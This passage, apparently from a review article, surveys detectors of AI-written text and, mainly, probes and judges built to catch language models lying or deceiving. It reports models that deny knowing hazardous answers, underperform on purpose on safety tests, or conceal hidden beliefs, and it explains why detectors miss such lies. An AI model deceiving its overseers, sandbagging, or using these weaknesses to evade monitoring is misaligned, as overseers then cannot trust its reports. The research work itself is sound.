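Muse-Glimmer is a clear example of a signal that a detector had not learned. The classifier trained on earlier Meta models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites at a 1% false alarm rate, but one trained on Muse-Glimmer itself caught 97.4%. TV must therefore have been at least about 0.974 − 0.01 = 0.964 even when the old classifier missed most of the rewrites. Collecting more text would not have helped that classifier if it relied on the wrong words. If a detector's scores are reversed, more text makes it wrong more consistently.

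Base models are probably a similar case. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) reports that detectors tend to classify text from these models as human, which suggests that many detectors have learned the style of chatbots rather than general signs of machine authorship. Detectors can learn to recognize base-model text, however. After training on examples from a base model, the detector in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* classified 97.3% of texts correctly in a test on that model.

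*When Detection Fails* (2025) comes closer to showing that AI-written text can lack a detectable signal. It used tweets from GPT-4o, both as released and after fine-tuning on human tweets. With a classifier trained on the same kind of text it was tested on, accuracy was almost perfect for the released model but nearly 30 percentage points lower for the fine-tuned one. Because tweets are short, the difference between human and machine writing may be too small to detect in one tweet but still detectable across a whole account.

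Even this doesn't prove that the signal is gone or that the total variation distance is small, because a better classifier might find what this one missed. A successful detector does prove that the distance is large. When a detector starts missing a new model's text, the practical test is to train a fresh one on samples from that model, but a teacher with a single suspicious essay usually doesn't know which model to sample.

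## Detectors of lying by language models

A lie by a language model can be word for word the same as an honest answer. For example, a model may say "I do not know the answer" when asked whether it knows the answer to a question about a dangerous virus. That reply is a lie if the model can answer the question and honest otherwise. A detector of AI-written text has to determine who wrote a sentence. In lie detection, the sentence is already known to come from the model, and the detector has to determine whether it conflicts with something the model represents as true.

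*Liars' Bench*, a benchmark by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025), counts an answer as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false, which excludes honest mistakes. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's "belief" here is whatever it consistently asserts when nothing gives it a reason to lie.

Strategic deception is a different target from false statements. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines it as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. A model writing a novel states falsehoods without deceiving anybody, and a model can deceive someone by leaving out an awkward fact.

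### Probes, judges and follow-up questions

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads these numbers at one layer. If hₜ is the list for token t of an answer, the probe calculates

sₜ = w · hₜ + b,

a weighted sum of the numbers plus a constant b. The score for an answer of T tokens is the average,

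S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T,

and the detector raises an alarm if S is above the threshold. This costs almost nothing, because the model computes the activations anyway.

Another method is to give the transcript to a second language model, the judge, and ask whether the first one lied. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had GPT-5.5 Pro rate from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model had lied, and counted a score of 8 or more as an alarm. They removed the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) so that the judge couldn't read an order to lie. The judge could still see the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

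Researchers can also ask the suspect model follow-up questions. Cooney and colleagues ask "did you lie?" Because a model that has just lied may deny it, they run a probe on the activations at the "yes" or "no" instead of trusting the reply. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, ask 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. For each question, they measure how much more probable "yes" is than "no", then train a classifier to recognize which patterns of these 50 numbers tend to follow a lie.

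### A probe trained on simple facts

Much of the later work builds on a probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how it is trained:

1. A prompt asks the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world.
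2. The researchers supply the model's answer themselves. It is the same factual statement in both cases, for example one about blue whales.
3. They discard the last five tokens, so that the probe can't learn from whether the statement turns out to be true.
4. The probe learns to tell from the remaining activations which of the two prompts the model received.

The training data therefore contain no lie that the model itself produced. The probe still did well on much richer scenarios. In one, a model acting as a trading bot uses an inside tip, and its boss then asks whether it had one. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on a safety test. Natarajan and colleagues report AUCs above 0.96 on such datasets.

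The original paper also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The method described in the paper averages the scores within each answer and sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary answers exceed it. The code instead set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens pooled from all the answers. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the calibration, detection in the role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

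### New models and new kinds of lie

A lie detector's equivalent of an unseen generator can be a new model, a new kind of lie or a new setting. A new model is the easiest to prepare for. Its activations are arranged differently, so it needs its own probe, but researchers can train one quickly.

The same recipe works better on some models than on others. Cooney and colleagues prompted 31 models to lie about trivia and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Chance is 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill recipe scored from 0.64 to 0.95 and did better on more capable models. The judge scored 0.98 on several recent models but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that writes no chain of thought. Without visible reasoning, a wrong answer to a trivia question may look like an honest mistake.

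New kinds of lie cause more trouble. *Liars' Bench* contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models, in seven datasets. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, describe four of them:

- The model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, for example that it is human.
- A model trained to keep the user's gender secret denies knowing it.
- Faced with a harmful request, the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that it can answer correctly.
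- The model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer.

Probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions performed close to chance on most of the seven datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to everyday requests. On the last kind of lie in the list, the benchmark's probe for Llama had an AUC of 0.12, meaning it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe on a deeper layer and got an AUC of 0.94, but at the 1% threshold it caught none of the 139 lies. Like one of the image detectors in *REALIS*, it usually ranked the deceptive answers above the honest ones but scored them all below the threshold.

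Moustafa and colleagues found the same reversal in a different model. They trained several types of probe on a separate collection of lies and tested them on false denials, where most AUCs were between 0.12 and 0.19. A probe trained on half of the false denials had an AUC of about 0.94 on the other half, so the activations did contain a signal that the other probes had not learned.

The transcript judge was the strongest detector on *Liars' Bench* overall, but it couldn't detect these denials, because nothing in the transcript shows whether the model could answer the question. Al Zami and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the model's activations. They took 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, wrote the same denial after each one, and measured the average difference in activations between the two sets. They then tested this difference on 78 lies and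 112 honest answers from Llama that all read "I do not know the answer." The AUC was 0.79, only modestly better than the 0.73 that the best few per cent of random directions reached. The method also worked on Mistral, but it barely worked on Qwen and didn't work on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies.

Detectors with these AUCs are far from usable. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors on four models, setting thresholds to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. None of the detectors caught half of the lies on any model. False alarms can be just as much of a problem. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* warns that a shift between training and use can produce too many for anyone to review.

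Two further experiments tested detectors on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on models told to lie about simple facts. With the most data and full access to the activations, the probes' average AUC was 0.99 on new statements of this kind and 0.67 on other kinds of lie. Training on more examples often made the probes slightly worse at detecting the other kinds, perhaps because they fitted the first kind more closely.

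Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models as lie detectors in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. The detectors had an AUC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training and 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Their success on other kinds depended on surface similarity to the training lies. Training on cases where a model denied being able to work with text art helped with cases where it pretended to be bad at chess, since both involve a claimed inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. A detector can therefore pass a held-out test because the held-out lies happen to resemble the training lies, as easily as it could with MIPGAN-I and MIPGAN-II.

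Qwen3-235B, a larger model with no special training, had AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 when Hopkins and colleagues asked it to detect the lies. However, some of the transcripts included an explicit instruction to lie, so they are trivial to classify for a judge that can read the whole conversation.

### Models trained to lie

A model that lies because of its training may differ from one that lies because it was prompted to. To test this, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. One treats every user as female, for example by translating "I went to the bakery" into French with feminine endings, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The table compares median results on the fine-tuned models with results on the same base models when prompted to lie.

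| Detector | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 50 unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Cooney and colleagues then prompted an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, which produced the same behaviour without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe worked well on this model, so fine-tuning probably caused the probe's drop in performance on the trained version. The other two detectors failed on both versions, so they apparently couldn't detect this kind of lie.

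The judge did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the judge reads the chain of thought, and the researchers kept only lies where the chain of thought showed the hidden belief, so a model that lied without writing down its reasoning would be a harder test.

### A contest with hidden lies

The closest counterpart to NIST's sequestered data is a contest held in summer 2026. According to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), the organisers had the datasets of induced lies produced in advance. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, written by one of the competing teams, reports that in the practice stage detectors ran without internet access on two validation sets, and teams could submit every 30 minutes. Teams therefore had far more opportunity to tune their detectors than on the Bologna platform.

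The contest's standard judge had AUCs of 0.95 to 0.97 on one validation set and 0.53 to 0.61 on the other. EleutherAI had the judge answer the question itself before seeing the suspect's reply, then check the reply claim by claim. After many rounds of adjustment, this raised the AUCs on the harder set to between 0.86 and 0.92. Because the method mainly checks facts, it would flag an honest mistake and miss a lie about anything outside the judge's knowledge. EleutherAI also tested five linear probes, each of which gave reversed scores on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

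The final ranking used ten held-out datasets. Al Zami and colleagues could run their main detector on eight of them, where its average AUC of 0.66 placed it 16th among 30 entries. A probe trained on instruction pairs would have come fifth with 0.78. The top-ranked detector with access to the activations had the suspect model judge its own transcript.

### What the probes learned instead

A probe trained on instruction pairs can learn a shortcut. In the Goldowsky-Dill data, the "honest" and "deceptive" examples differ only in the prompt, so a probe can tell them apart by detecting the prompt's effect on the model rather than deception. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and token choices, and the choice of prompt accounted for about 71% of the variation in performance.

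They suggest choosing a prompt to suit the kind of deception expected. Across ten datasets, the original prompt had an average AUC of 0.69, and the best prompt for each dataset averaged 0.80. But they picked those prompts after seeing the results. A single prompt chosen beforehand reached 0.72, which is closer to what someone facing an unknown kind of lie could expect.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested such shortcuts with role-play. They had three models answer factual questions normally and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, each answer kept its own prompt, so a probe could do well by noticing the role-play. In the second, they placed both the true and the false answer after the role-play prompt. A third test separated truth from obedience. The model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in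 square brackets, and the choice was between "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. These are the AUCs for Llama:

| Probe | Different prompts | Same role-play prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Trained on DolusChat | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

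DolusChat pairs a true and a false answer to the same prompt, which explains why the DolusChat probe still worked in the second test. In the third test, all three older probes mostly rated true answers that disobeyed instructions as less honest than false answers that obeyed them.

The new probe's perfect score in the third test is expected, because its training data include questions where the prompt requires a wrong answer. Its result in the second test is more informative, because it had not trained on any of these characters. Other shortcuts probably remain, because on Gemma 4 the "did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two similar ones but had an AUC of 0.17 with the shared role-play prompt.

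### Nobody is sure which answers are deceptive

von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther's answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model asserts in its normal role. They justify this on safety grounds, since a user receives the same false information either way. For Smith and colleagues, who want to detect strategic deception, role-play is one of three reasons why such labels can't be trusted.

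Smith and colleagues take an example from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own knowledge. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When asked who was likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often named an AI safety researcher. The model may have been playing a part, as an actor does, without trying to deceive anyone.

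A prompt can also change what the model represents as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. With the MASK prompts, a simple request to stop role-playing nearly always worked. They conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed the model's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest answer.

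Finally, deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a response to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe anything.

If the examples labelled "deceptive" involve fiction, instructions to say something false, or topics such as bioweapons, a detector can score well by recognising those features. A high score then doesn't show that the detector would catch a model that misleads people to get something.

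Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for known falsehoods and ignore intent, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could label an answer deceptive only if the chain of thought states an intention to deceive, but then they would label unstated deception as honest, and the detector may learn to detect only written intentions. They could also train models to deceive, but Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models from earlier work and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

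Even the simpler labels are unreliable. About a quarter of the labels in Hopkins and colleagues' data changed when GPT-5 rechecked them with full information. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the answer key for Llama's replies in the *Liars' Bench* multiple-choice set, and its answers differed from the key for 34% of the replies labeled as lies. The checker also makes mistakes, but if it were right every time and those replies were honest, a perfect lie detector would appear to miss about a third of the lies.

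Cooney and colleagues think that a detector of something merely correlated with lying could still help an auditor who has other evidence. But they consider current methods far too weak to support a confident claim that a model has no hidden goal.

### How far the morph evidence carries over

A poor result on a lie benchmark may be the fault of the detector or of the labels, and a good one may mean that both rely on the same shortcut. Labels for morphs are more certain because the tester made every fake and knows which two people are in it, so when a detector missed hand-made morphs in NIST's test, the labels were not in doubt.

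Differential morph detectors compare an image with a trusted photo to find traces of a second person. Lie detectors also lack a firm equivalent of that second person, because nobody has shown that every lie leaves a common trace in a model's activations. The reversed scores suggest that current probes haven't found one. The closest equivalent of the trusted photo is the model's answer to the same question without pressure. That comparison works for trivia, but a model concealing a goal might conceal it in every conversation, including those without pressure.

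The lessons about test design also apply to lie detectors, because they don't depend on what is being faked. Testers should hold out whole kinds of lie from training, along with their close relatives. They should take honest answers from the same settings as the lies, fix the threshold in advance and report results for each kind of lie separately. Training a model to avoid being flagged by a probe can also weaken the probe, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

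NIST's error rates can't be used to estimate how many lies a probe would catch, because they reflect particular faces, cameras and morphing tools. No comparable rates exist for the strategic deception that most worries Smith and colleagues, because researchers still lack examples they can confidently label.
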